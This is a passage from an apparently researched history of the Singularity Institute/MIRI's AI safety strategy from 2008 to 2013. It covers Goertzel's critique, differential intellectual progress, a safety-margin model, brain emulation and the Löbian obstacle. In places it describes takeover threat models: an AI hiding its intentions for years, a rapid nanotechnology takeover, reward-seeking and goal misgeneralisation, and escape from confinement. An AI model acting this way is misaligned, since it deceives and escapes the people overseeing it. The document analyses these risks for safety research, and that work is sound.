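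Slowing AI can also be local, at least on a small scale, because a funder who turns down an AGI project, or a researcher who leaves one, does not need a majority. In 2008, the year the chapter came out, the Institute was helping to fund an AGI project called OpenCog, which it later dropped. OpenCog carried on without the Institute, so dropping it probably had little effect, but a charity with a few employees could expect only small effects from research too.

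### The argument for theory before AGI

By 2006 Yudkowsky had most of the argument that would guide the Institute for the next decade. It has four premises.

1. An AGI's goals are not safe by default.
2. People cannot add safety at the end, once they have built the rest of the AGI.
3. There may be no second try.
4. If the Institute does not do the work, others probably will not do it in time.

If all four are true, somebody has to work out the theory of Friendly AI before AGI arrives, and a small charity that understands this should probably do it.

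Yudkowsky supported the first premise with an old, possibly apocryphal story about researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks. It did well in tests but was useless to the army. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. An AI's makers could make the same mistake about what they had taught it to want. It would behave well in the laboratory, where pursuing its learned goal also produced what they wanted, and go wrong only when it was powerful enough to achieve that goal without doing so.

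For the second premise, Yudkowsky pointed to the methods that AI researchers were improving. Researchers could not see how a neural network made its decisions. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by trial and error, produced code that might also do something nobody had asked for. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times and keep exactly the same goal, and he did not think anyone could add this property to a finished system of either kind. He feared that the field would one day have a full set of powerful methods for building an unfriendly AI and would have to redo thirty years of work to build a Friendly one. He was right to single out neural networks, since the strongest AI systems now use them and their makers still understand them poorly. It is less clear that this makes safety impossible to add, since most current safety work is an attempt to add it.

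The third premise depends on how quickly an AI could turn intelligence into power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learned to predict how proteins fold, ordered custom proteins by post, and used them to build the first nanotechnological machines, all in about a week. He presented this as something he had made up, and argued that a smarter mind would find a better route. This kind of argument is hard to test, because whenever someone finds an obstacle in one route, its defenders can reply that the AI would take another. But the premise requires only that the first seriously dangerous failure be one from which people cannot recover, so a patient AI that hid its intentions for ten years could satisfy it too.

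There was good evidence for the fourth premise at the time. When Yudkowsky looked for technical work on Friendly AI, he found mainly short, nontechnical papers that did not refer to one another. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading textbook discussed the risks and called for more research, but Yudkowsky considered it an exception. He blamed the lack of technical work on the field's history of broken promises, which he thought had made researchers embarrassed to talk about human-level AI. They assumed that anyone working on its safety was claiming to be close to building it. But the premise could become false quite quickly. If the Institute's warnings succeeded, others would begin to do the work, and the case for a small charity doing it would weaken.

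A person can doubt each premise and still support the research. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent probability, and treats them as independent, will think there is a 24 per cent chance that all of them are true. If human survival depends on the outcome, that is more than enough to justify a few salaries, though not enough to justify telling everyone else in AI to stop.

The list also omits a premise the strategy needs, that people can develop a useful theory before they have an AGI to study. Most of Yudkowsky's arguments show that such a theory would be valuable, but not that it is possible.

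### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, criticized the argument mostly for this missing premise. He had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years, and had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute while it was funding his project. In October 2010, after some of the Institute's followers told him that his work might kill everyone, he replied with the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the think tank IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) also published.

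Goertzel used "the Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof, or something close to one, that it is safe will very probably end the human race. He complained that he could find no clear argument for it and had to construct one himself. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon have little respect for them. An AGI is fairly likely to improve itself very fast once it reaches a certain level. If it does so without a provably Friendly design, it will probably not respect people's right to exist.

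Goertzel found the first point plausible but thought that human values were robust, since they have changed a great deal over history and exist in many forms. One reply is that even if an AGI's values never drift, its programmers may fail to give it human values in the first place, as the army's researchers failed to give their network the idea of a tank. Goertzel came close to agreeing when he argued against proofs of safety, writing that human values were nebulous and always shifting, and that people understood them mostly through experience and empathy. If nobody can write these values down precisely, there is reason to doubt both that a proof is possible and that an AGI will have them.

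Goertzel was more persuasive about proof. A proof about a program applies to the real world only under assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. Even a perfect proof that an AGI will pursue a certain goal is of little use if nobody can say what the goal should be. Goertzel also believed that any AGI that could run on realistic computers would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power, and he thought the Institute had published nothing as close to a provably safe design. His objection counts more against a complete proof than against theory in general, since engineers still do calculations before they build a bridge even though they cannot prove it will never fall down.

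Goertzel proposed that researchers start with limited AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study the systems' behavior, including their ethics, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide, with far better knowledge, whether to go on to superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. He pointed out that experiment and theory had grown together this way for centuries. He thought a sudden leap in ability was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that level.

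If he was right, his plan had a great advantage over the Institute's, because researchers would be studying real systems instead of guessing about imaginary ones. The tank story shows what could go wrong. A robot butler that behaves well may have good values, or bad ones and no opportunity to act on them. The experiments help only if researchers can tell the difference before they build something stronger, which requires some theory in advance. But a mathematician who has never seen an AGI may also prove theorems about the wrong kind of machine. Each side had found a real weakness in the other's method, but neither argued convincingly that its own would be enough.

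The last step of Goertzel's plan is its weakest. He wanted humanity to be able to pause if the experiments had worrying results, but he also wrote that people would not voluntarily stop technological progress, whatever he or anyone else did. Once the early systems existed, many groups would know how to build them, and most or all would have to agree to a pause. In Yudkowsky's terms, the plan starts as a local strategy but becomes majoritarian at best.

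Goertzel also appealed to the people who die while AGI is delayed. Around 2010, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.8 per cent of the population. Even if an AGI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only people already alive, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. These deaths are a serious reason not to delay, but not a decisive one unless the extra year would do very little for safety.

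Finally, Goertzel claimed that most other knowledgeable futurists who had come across the Scary Idea rejected it, and named Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil. He cited no source. Bostrom had warned since 2001 that a badly programmed superintelligence could kill everyone, but that is weaker than saying it very probably would unless somebody proved otherwise. Goertzel may therefore have been right that Bostrom did not hold the Scary Idea as worded, but he was wrong if he meant to cite him as an opponent of putting safety first.

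### The plan of August 2011

The Institute had by then given up its original aim of building an AGI itself. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the Institute "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". Goertzel reported in 2010 that the Institute's research group was not trying to build anything, which he attributed to the Scary Idea.

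In August 2011 the Singularity Institute adopted a strategic plan that put theory first. Its first core strategy was to solve open research problems in Friendly AI theory and other relevant fields. The other two were to find more people and money, and to run the organisation better. The plan does not set a timetable for building an AI or propose slowing down anyone else's work on one.

It also gave little detail about what the problems were, and the first task under the first strategy was to clarify them. The Institute would then look for people who could solve them, at universities and at mathematics and programming contests, and would offer large cash prizes for solutions if its income grew. It also planned to estimate the current level of risk and to model how an intelligence explosion might happen. Yudkowsky, its best-known theorist, was to finish his books on rationality before returning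 to Friendly AI. The Institute's strategy now put theory first, but the Institute had yet to do most of its own theoretical work.

The plan does not name Bostrom's principle, and it mentions FHI only as a possible partner for workshops. A short strategic plan may leave out the ideas behind it, so the omission alone does not rule out Bostrom's influence, but earlier documents suggest that the Institute had reached most of the strategy by itself. *The Plan to Singularity* already argued for developing AI before nanotechnology. The surviving copy dates from 25 April 2001, a few days after Bostrom's talk at the Foresight gathering. But Yudkowsky had built the whole document around the race between the two technologies, and by that date he was already calling much of it obsolete, so he almost certainly had the idea before he could have heard it from Bostrom.

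The Institute borrowed Bostrom's concept of existential risk, and his list of disasters helped Yudkowsky to compare AI with other dangers. Bostrom's paper may also have influenced the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, which came out a few weeks after the paper's draft. Bostrom's short section on differential technological development compared one technology with another, such as vaccines with biological weapons, whereas Yudkowsky compared two kinds of knowledge about the same technology. He noticed that faster computers would help people build an AI but would not help them make it Friendly.

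In 2001 Yudkowsky had taken this as a reason to hurry. In the 2006 chapter he counted anything that increased computing power as a net negative, although in 1999 he had wanted to protect Moore's law. His new view implies that some AI progress is harmful even when it is useful and nobody misuses it, because it brings AGI closer without making it safer. Following Bostrom's principle, the Institute would have tried both to slow such progress and to speed up work on safety theory. The 2011 plan took up only the work on theory, which was the one of these tasks that a few people could do.

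## Differential intellectual progress, 2011–2012

Within a year of the 2011 plan, Muehlhauser and Salamon had named the Institute's strategy and tied it to Bostrom's principle near the end of *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter for Springer's academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Most of the chapter makes the Institute's usual case for worrying about AGI, which Muehlhauser and Salamon think will quite possibly be built this century. One advantage AGI would have is the ability to copy itself. With a hundred times the income, a group of copies with a shared goal could buy more computers and get almost a hundred times as many working hours in a day, which a person could not do. Muehlhauser and Salamon admit that experts are bad at forecasting AI, but they deny that this excuses anyone from forecasting, since a donor who turns down safety research because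 the future is uncertain is still betting that AGI is not close.

### Widening Bostrom's principle

Muehlhauser and Salamon then quoted Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and hasten beneficial ones, and objected that it covered too little. They thought a good outcome also depended on solving problems in decision theory and value theory before the first AGI was built. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants, and value theory is the study of what is worth wanting. Neither field produces technology in the ordinary sense, but a philosopher who worked out how an AI should choose between conflicting moral theories might make the first AGI much safer.

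They therefore recommended differential intellectual progress, which they defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI is safe.

The definition classifies research by its effect on risk, whatever the subject. Faster computers, better algorithms, larger datasets and much of neuroscience count as risk-increasing on this view, although they would also help people build a Friendly AI. Building a Friendly AI requires both the means of building an AGI and a theory of how to make it safe, while building an AI carelessly requires only the means. Ordinary computer security counts as risk-reducing, because well-protected machines would be harder for an AI to take over.

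Yudkowsky had already compared these two kinds of knowledge in 2001. Muehlhauser and Salamon turned his comparison into a general rule and presented it as an extension of Bostrom's.

### Is the older principle a special case?

They also wrote that differential technological development was a special case of differential intellectual progress. Much of what Bostrom wanted does fit within that principle, since developing a vaccine produces knowledge that reduces risk, and declining to research a new biological weapon avoids producing knowledge that increases it.

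The claim fails for weapons that people already know how to make. Bostrom wanted to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, and to delay the proliferation of biological weapons as well as their development. If a country that knows how to make such a weapon signs a treaty not to build it for twenty years, the treaty does what Bostrom recommended, but nobody has learned anything about the weapon or refrained from learning it. The negotiators had to think hard about the terms, but if that makes the treaty intellectual work, the word "intellectual" excludes hardly anything, because almost everything people do on purpose takes some thought.

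Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk, compared the two terms and accepted the claim that differential intellectual progress includes all of Bostrom's differential technological development. Its diagram shows Bostrom's principle as a circle wholly inside the newer one. But the same comparison treats the spread of democracy to a country that already knows about it as a political development, and probably not an intellectual one. A treaty not to build a known weapon seems similar, so part of the inner circle should extend outside the larger one. Convergence Analysis also proposed a broader principle, differential progress, which drops the word "intellectual" from Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition and would cover the treaty.

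A second mismatch is that Bostrom wanted to hasten beneficial technologies in general, and protective ones above all. A better mosquito net saves children's lives but does little about the risk of human extinction. It fits Bostrom's principle as he worded it, though only marginally, and falls outside a principle that mentions only risk. The two principles therefore overlap heavily, but neither contains the other.

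The change from "retard" to "prioritise" probably mattered more to the Institute than the change from "development" to "progress". Bostrom told people to retard dangerous technologies. Muehlhauser and Salamon told them to prioritise, which a charity can do by hiring two mathematicians, without trying to slow anyone else's work. Slowing things down also fits awkwardly under the heading of "progress", as one reader told Convergence Analysis, whose author agreed that "development" would have been clearer. But the Institute had not dropped the idea of slowing. When a reader asked Muehlhauser whether the Institute's reasoning implied that humanity should not speed up AI in general, he said that it did, and that this was a key part of the recommendation.

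### The Nanny AI

Goertzel offered a different way to get safety theory finished in time. His 2010 essay had mentioned an "AGI Nanny", and a 2012 article described it in more detail. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would have a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would stop people from building dangerous technologies, would not change its own goals or rapidly raise its own intelligence, and would avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which would give humanity time to work out what that AI should be like.

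Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that a Nanny AI might require solutions to most of the problems that a Friendly AI does. Goertzel's specification supports this claim. The Nanny's goals would have to stay the same as its picture of the world changed. To avoid doing what most people would oppose, it would have to know a great deal about human values. It would also need to have the goal of giving up power on schedule, even though power makes nearly any goal easier to achieve.

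That is a good reason to doubt that the Nanny is a shortcut, but it does not show that the Nanny would be as hard to build as a Friendly AI. A system that only has to keep the world roughly as it is for a while can work with a cruder idea of what is good, because its successors can correct its mistakes. Goertzel could say that this avoids most of the philosophical work. But that is true only if people can survive the mistakes, and an AI strong enough to police every laboratory on Earth could make mistakes they would not survive.

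### From a principle to a list of problems

Muehlhauser's *So You Want to Save the World* (2011) listed the problems that needed solving, and he and Salamon cited it to support the claim about decision theory and value theory. He divided the problems into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. He called the list a first step and warned that he had probably stated all of the problems poorly, since finding an exact statement was part of the work. He was encouraged by precedents such as Claude Shannon, who had made the vague idea of information measurable.

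Bostrom's principle is a single item in that list, under strategy, where Muehlhauser asks which kinds of differential technological development people should encourage, and how. By 2012 he had made the principle the broader category and placed technical problems under it. In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of his online book *Facing the Singularity*, he told general readers that the world needed differential intellectual progress, and gave four of the technical problems as examples.

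One problem is self-modification. An AI that can rewrite the way it makes decisions needs a way to tell whether the new version will serve its goals better. A programmer can compare two versions of a chess program by having them play each other ten thousand times, but an AI that will face unprecedented situations cannot test them all. It needs a reason to trust its successor's reasoning, and here Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, poses an obstacle for standard decision theories. An agent that reasons about itself can also get very simple choices wrong. If it is offered either five dollars or ten and knows that it always picks the better option, it can conclude that five dollars would have to be the better option if it picked the five, and so take the five.

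The next example is a change in an AI's ontology, the list of kinds of thing that exist, which its goals refer to. In a paper for the Institute in May 2011, Peter de Blanc pointed out that when an AI replaces this list, its old goals may no longer mean anything definite. For example, an AI might start with a model of the world that contains people as basic objects, and with the goal of protecting them. After it studies biology and physics, its new model might contain only cells, or only particles. It would then have to decide which arrangements of particles were the "people" it was supposed to protect, and whether they include an embryo, a patient in a permanent coma or a brain running as software. If it decides differently from its makers, it may do something they didn't want, even if they gave it exactly the goal they intended.

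Muehlhauser's third problem is how an AI could learn what people want. Experiments show that human choices do not follow any consistent ranking of outcomes, so the AI has no consistent preferences to copy. Economists and computer scientists had methods for extracting preferences from behaviour, but only on narrow matters, such as what a particular piece of decision software needed to know. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward signal, gives an AI the goal of getting reward rather than doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Daniel Dewey had proposed agents that start out uncertain about what to value and learn it, though Muehlhauser considered this only a beginning. An alternative was to let actual people reflect on their values for a very long time, possibly as emulations.

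The last of the four is moral uncertainty. Philosophers may not settle what is good before AGI arrives, so an AI may need a way to act well without knowing which moral theory is right. Muehlhauser mentioned Bostrom's proposal of an imaginary parliament, in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Delegates with a tenth of the seats would lose most votes, but they could trade their support on other questions for a win on the one that matters most under their theory.

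The four differ in how clearly they reduce risk. A company that didn't care about safety would have little use for the moral parliament, but it might find a theory of stable self-modification very useful, because a system that can improve itself without breaking is more capable as well as safer. Muehlhauser conceded that most of the work on safe architectures would also bring unfriendly AI closer, and he counted deciding what to publish among the strategic problems.

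### The strategic questions

The other strategic questions were about where to put money and people. Muehlhauser asked how to predict technology, since changing the order of inventions requires some idea of the order they would otherwise come in. He found no method with a proven record over long periods. He also asked how to prevent an arms race over AGI. Shulman had suggested that countries develop it under joint control. Muehlhauser's remaining questions were whether training people to think more rationally or be more benevolent would reduce the risk, and which remaining problems people could leave to the AI.

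He also asked whether a group with ten years ahead of it should start research at once, or spend seven years recruiting and raising money and the last three on research. Over those ten years, recruiting first produces more research only if the group then works more than 3.3 times as fast. Over a longer period, a much smaller gain in speed is enough.

In 2012 Muehlhauser gave general readers simpler advice: donate to organisations such as the Institute and FHI, and persuade AI researchers, philanthropists and other influential people to take safety seriously. He headed the Institute, a small charity, so one would expect him to recommend this. Readers could not easily check the strategic reasoning behind the advice, because little of it was public. He wrote that year that researchers at the two institutes and others had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy, that the Institute had held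 a series of ten-hour meetings in January, and that much of the result would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book.

The list left out many of the proposals people had made. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, covered far more. It appeared first as a technical report in 2013 and then as a journal article, and it divided the proposals into three groups. In the first, society would regulate research, give up the technology or enhance humans so that they keep up. In the second, people would constrain an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to a sealed computer. In the third, they would make it safe by design, for example by building an AGI that only answers questions, one that learns human values or one that acts as Goertzel's Nanny.

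Sotala and Yampolskiy treated differential technological progress as one of several proposals for what society could do. Under Muehlhauser and Salamon's wider definition, it hardly competes with the other proposals, because research on confinement, question-answering systems and value learning would all count as risk-reducing progress. The principle is that such work should come before AGI, but it does not help anyone choose between the proposals, as a charity with money for three researchers must.

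### The safety margin

*The AI Problem, with Solutions* describes all this as a race between safety research and capabilities research, and admits that this is an oversimplification. Muehlhauser wrote that capabilities research was ahead and extending its lead because humanity was putting more effort into it. He did not say how far either side had to go. This report uses its own simple model, with invented numbers, to make the comparison exact.

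Let safety theory need S units of work, of which people do a units each year, and let AGI need C units, of which they do b each year. A unit can be one researcher's work for a year. The safety margin M is the number of years until AGI minus the number of years until the theory is ready:

M = C/b − S/a

With S = 40, a = 1, C = 3000 and b = 100, AGI arrives after 30 years and the theory after 40. M is −10 years, so the theory comes ten years too late.

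In this model, safety work finishes first whenever a/b is greater than S/C, so it does not need as much effort as capabilities work. In the example, it gets one hundredth as much effort and needs one seventy-fifth to finish in time. If the theory took only 20 units, M would be +10 years with the same hundredfold imbalance. Muehlhauser was right that far more people worked on capabilities, but he could not tell from that alone which kind of work was ahead, and no one had a good estimate of S or C. The value of a Nanny AI also depends on how much safety work it needs. If it needed 30 units where a Friendly AI needs 40, it would be ready just in time, but if it needed 39 it would hardly help.

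The model also shows why a small group might prefer to add safety research. A second safety researcher doubles a and brings the theory forward by 20 years, which changes M from −10 to +10. If one of the hundred capabilities researchers quits instead, AGI is delayed by less than four months. A third safety researcher brings the theory forward by about seven more years, which is still far more than that delay. These results depend on how few people work on safety in the example. If thousands already did, adding one more would make much less difference.

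The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that researchers can divide the work without loss, although some proofs have to wait for others, and a second researcher may not be able to help with the step on which the first is stuck. It holds the rates constant, although success in either field attracts money and people. As a reader of the Convergence Analysis comparison pointed out, economists study how incentives steer research towards some technologies, which they call directed technical change. A better model would borrow from their work. The model also treats the two kinds of research as separate, which Muehlhauser doubted for work on architectures.

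Even with a positive margin, people are safe only if the builders of the AGI use the theory. With a negative margin, people might still avoid disaster, because an incomplete theory may help, depending on which part is missing. If Goertzel was right that people can learn the most important lessons only from early AGI systems, part of S cannot begin until most of C is complete, and hiring researchers early will not help with that part.

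The most serious omission is uncertainty. Suppose that S is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The average is still 40 and the average margin is still −10 years, but the theory now has an even chance of being ready ten years early. Otherwise it is thirty years late, and adding a second safety researcher would make it exactly on time. The average margin can therefore mislead people who care whether the theory is ready in time, and the probability that M is positive is a better measure for them.

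### The emulation dilemma

Whole brain emulation shows how hard it can be to tell whether a line of research reduces or increases risk. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave a roadmap for running a detailed copy of a human brain as software. In his 2011 list, Muehlhauser asked whether people should speed up this work so that emulated humans could solve the problems of Friendly AI, or whether the attempt would produce dangerous brain-inspired AI first. People in this debate used "brain-inspired AI" to mean a system that borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

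Salamon and Shulman had worked out much of the case for emulation, and the idea was popular in their circle. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer path to AGI. The participants had chosen to attend the Institute's own event, so their vote deserves less weight than the arguments.

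The main argument for emulations is that people know what humans are like. In a talk on her joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulations a relatively known quantity that would have human values, and acknowledged the drawback with a picture of marching soldiers. Because emulations would have human psychology, people could prepare for them by choosing carefully whom to copy and designing institutions that gave the copies reasons to behave well. People could also test a copy, restart it from the beginning and test it again, which is impossible with an employee, though Salamon allowed that moral objections might prevent this.

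Emulations could also think quickly. Salamon estimated that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If the leading country in a race for AGI had a similar lead, and could run emulations a thousand times faster than a human brain, the emulations would have four thousand years of thinking time in which to design safety measures. But the rival would still need only four calendar years to catch up, and may do so with an AI not based on the brain. Physical experiments would not go any faster. It is also far from clear that a person's values would survive four thousand years of thinking about AI safety.

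Her subtlest argument was about the speed of computers. Yudkowsky had expressed his worry about faster computers as a joke, a "Moore's Law of Mad Science" under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. But emulations also run on computers, so faster hardware speeds them up too and seems no faster to them. To an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a human, every other program seems to run a thousand times slower. Emulated researchers would have plenty of time to think and little computing power to waste, which should push them towards AI designs that they understand. It might also push them towards writing a lot of clever code, and people can understand a system well and still give it a bad goal.

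Salamon did not think a world of emulations would last. If human researchers can design an AGI, emulated ones can do it faster. Groups of copies of one person might take over, through economic competition or hacking. Somebody might experiment on the copies, save the versions that worked best, and end up with workers who had lost much of what makes people human. She still thought humanity's chances were probably better with emulations than without them.

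The safety margin model helps show how this judgment could be wrong. Emulated researchers working a thousand times faster would finish the 40 years of safety theory in about fifteen days. But capabilities researchers, if also emulated, would finish their 30 years of work in eleven days. Emulation would let safety research finish first only if safety had a larger share of the emulated researchers than it had of the human ones, or if those in charge of the emulations decided to wait. Salamon's example of a single leading country assumes something like this.

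These arguments all assume that faithful emulations already exist. Salamon was least certain about whether people should try to create them. Emulation needs fast hardware, detailed brain scans and enough computational neuroscience to turn the scans into a working model. She thought hardware progress would be hard to affect and that neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck. But progress on any of the three would also speed up brain-inspired AI, which could arrive first because it doesn't need to copy a brain faithfully.

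The Institute put the question to a group of experts at a two-day workshop after the Singularity Summit of 2011. According to its report on the workshop, the group thought brain-inspired AI was likely to come before emulation. The group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if people designed the first AGI from scratch, whether or not they tried to make it Friendly. Its best guess was that humanity should not accelerate the technologies behind emulation. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and less time to prepare meant a lower chance of success. The Institute acknowledged in the report that its method of collecting the experts' opinions had many shortcomings.

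This is compatible with the poll of 2009, since a person can think that emulations would be safer and still expect a push for them to produce something else. Invented figures for the other two cases can illustrate how likely a push would have to be to succeed. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 40 per cent if faithful emulation comes first and 5 per cent if brain-inspired AI does, and that without a push the first AGI would certainly be designed from scratch, with its 14 per cent chance. A push then improves the odds only if it leads to faithful emulation more than about 26 per cent of the time. Counting the lost years of preparation would raise that threshold. It would be much lower for someone who thinks brain-inspired AI would be no worse than AI designed from scratch.

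Advancing brain scanning might be better than advancing neuroscience in general, but only if careful projects had a large lead or the others were willing to wait. If good scans were ready before anyone had the computing power or the models to use them, the first people who could simulate a brain would have little reason to settle for a crude version. They could go straight to a faithful copy of a healthy adult and skip the brain-damaged or half-human minds that poor scans might produce. However, careless projects would have access to the same scans, and a project willing to build something crude could still start first.

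The workshop's argument that brain scanning is too risky because it might help the wrong project could also be applied to the Institute's own research on decision theory. The Institute answered that decision theory was probably a very small part of what a careless AGI project needed, that a safe AGI could hardly do without it, and that it brought talented people into safety work. These claims are plausible, but the Institute had not published an analysis of decision theory comparable to its report on emulation. A critic who thought Friendly AI almost hopeless without emulated researchers could accept all three and still conclude that the theory was not worth even slightly speeding up unfriendly AI.

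The dilemma persisted after the Institute changed its name. Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute chaired the *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) in Oxford, and the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included one talk on accelerating emulation and another on how an emulation's values might drift. On the other side, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* restates the workshop's worry more strongly. It argues that such research does harm until it fully succeeds, and that full success is difficult, though its author disclaims any expertise in neuroscience and says the opinions are mostly recent.

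Shulman's view has changed little. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (March 2023), he still warned that people who understood pieces of the brain could build an AGI from them before they could emulate any particular person. But he thought emulation was relatively promising as something to attempt with the help of early AGI. Salamon had raised the same possibility in her talk, where a limited and partly controlled AGI would make the emulations, which would then make a better AGI. This order removes the danger that emulation research will lead to the first AGI, but it requires the first AGI to be safe enough to work with before any emulations exist to help make it safe.

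## The turn to mathematical research and the dispute over it, 2012–2013

Muehlhauser's 2011 list had included mathematics alongside philosophy and strategy. In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would do much less public outreach and concentrate on the parts of Friendly AI theory that a mathematician could work on. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that this had been the organisation's goal for about a decade.

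### What MIRI gave up

Most of MIRI's earlier writing either explained the risks of AI to newcomers or dealt with strategy, such as how AI might develop and what people could do about it now. MIRI thought more explanations would add little, because Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey and Bostrom's book were forthcoming. It was also unsure that more outreach would achieve much. FHI was doing more of it, a new centre was starting at Cambridge, and both had the prestige of a famous university.

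MIRI still valued good strategy research but found it hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because insiders had written down little of their thinking. Strategy research also depends on assumptions about AI that many academics reject, whereas a mathematician can enjoy a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters to the world. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

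The same reasoning counted against working on philosophy. MIRI used "philosophy problem" to mean any question that nobody could yet state precisely, such as what humanity would value after long reflection. It hoped that all such questions would eventually become mathematics, but in the meantime it would work on questions that were already precise.

MIRI planned to begin with workshops for four to eight people, rather than hire many mathematicians, to find out cheaply who could make progress and under what conditions. Each workshop would cost about $5,000. The 2011 plan would have added two researchers if MIRI raised an extra $500,000, enough to hold a hundred workshops. MIRI's *2013 in Review*, on Friendly AI research, reports 227 serious applications between June and December. By the end of the year, MIRI had judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of them had attended a workshop. About half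 of the 23 were researchers it had barely known before. Nate Soares, who would succeed Muehlhauser as director in 2015, prepared by studying textbooks that MIRI recommended on its website.

The money and the new people went to mathematics, but strategic research continued. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it, and MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) lists four papers written for journals and four book chapters under strategic research.

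### Muehlhauser's reasons and Yudkowsky's

In June Muehlhauser set out a moral argument for the new work in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013). Effective altruism is the attempt to do as much good as possible with one's resources. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Beckstead, he argued that nearly all the good at stake lies in the far future, and that a superintelligence would probably shape that future more than anything else. He compared the situation to launching a probe at solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach. What people do on Earth will affect those systems only if it affects the contents of the probe.

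The argument also depends on the premise that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. Muehlhauser called this the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. It is also the only part that favours Friendly AI research over alternatives such as better forecasting or more strategy research, so the essay is mainly a case for caring about AI.

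He gave more specific reasons on 27 October 2013, when he and Yudkowsky met three critics: Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a 62-page edited transcript of the meeting.

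Muehlhauser said that somebody had to start making technical progress and that nobody else would. But he gave more weight to the side benefits. He expected to learn some things about strategy only by trying to build a Friendly AI, such as how many of the designs close to a good one are worse than the paperclip maker. Technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he was already recruiting workshop participants to a reading group on the draft of Bostrom's book. Academics also took more notice of technical work. FHI, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Centre for Effective Altruism now did much of the work that MIRI used to do.

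On these grounds the mathematics could be worth funding even if no AGI ever used it. But such a programme is hard to judge. A theorem with no application may still have helped recruit someone, so a lack of applications is only weak evidence of failure.

Yudkowsky's simpler reason was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and he did not expect that to change, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some careless AGI project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to care about safety from the beginning, whether or not they worked at MIRI. Muehlhauser hoped that MIRI would never have to build an AGI itself. The words "as necessary" in the 2013 mission statement were a compromise the two had negotiated.

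### Why an agent cannot trust its copy

The best-known problem from this period is the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, a programmer at Google, described it in a 20,000-word draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which they had refined at the workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. An agent "tiles" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, which in turn approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Such agents served as a model of the self-modification problem on Muehlhauser's list.

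Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing that matters. It should then build a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The proof has to rest on the successor's design, because the agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance. If the agent could predict all of them, the successor would hardly be smarter than the agent.

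Suppose the successor follows the same rule and reasons in the same logic, T. By inspecting the successor's design, the parent can prove that it will take an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is actually safe, the parent must show that such proofs are reliable. But the parent also reasons in T, so it would have to show this using T itself.

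Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. By the theorem, if T proves □S → S, where □S means "there is a proof of S in T", then T proves S. The proof works for any logic that can handle ordinary arithmetic. It uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to □L → S, or "if T proves L, then S".

1. L is equivalent to □L → S, so a proof of one yields a proof of the other. T can establish this about itself, which gives □L → □(□L → S).
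2. If T proves an implication and also its first half, it proves the second half. T can establish this too, so □L → (□□L → □S).
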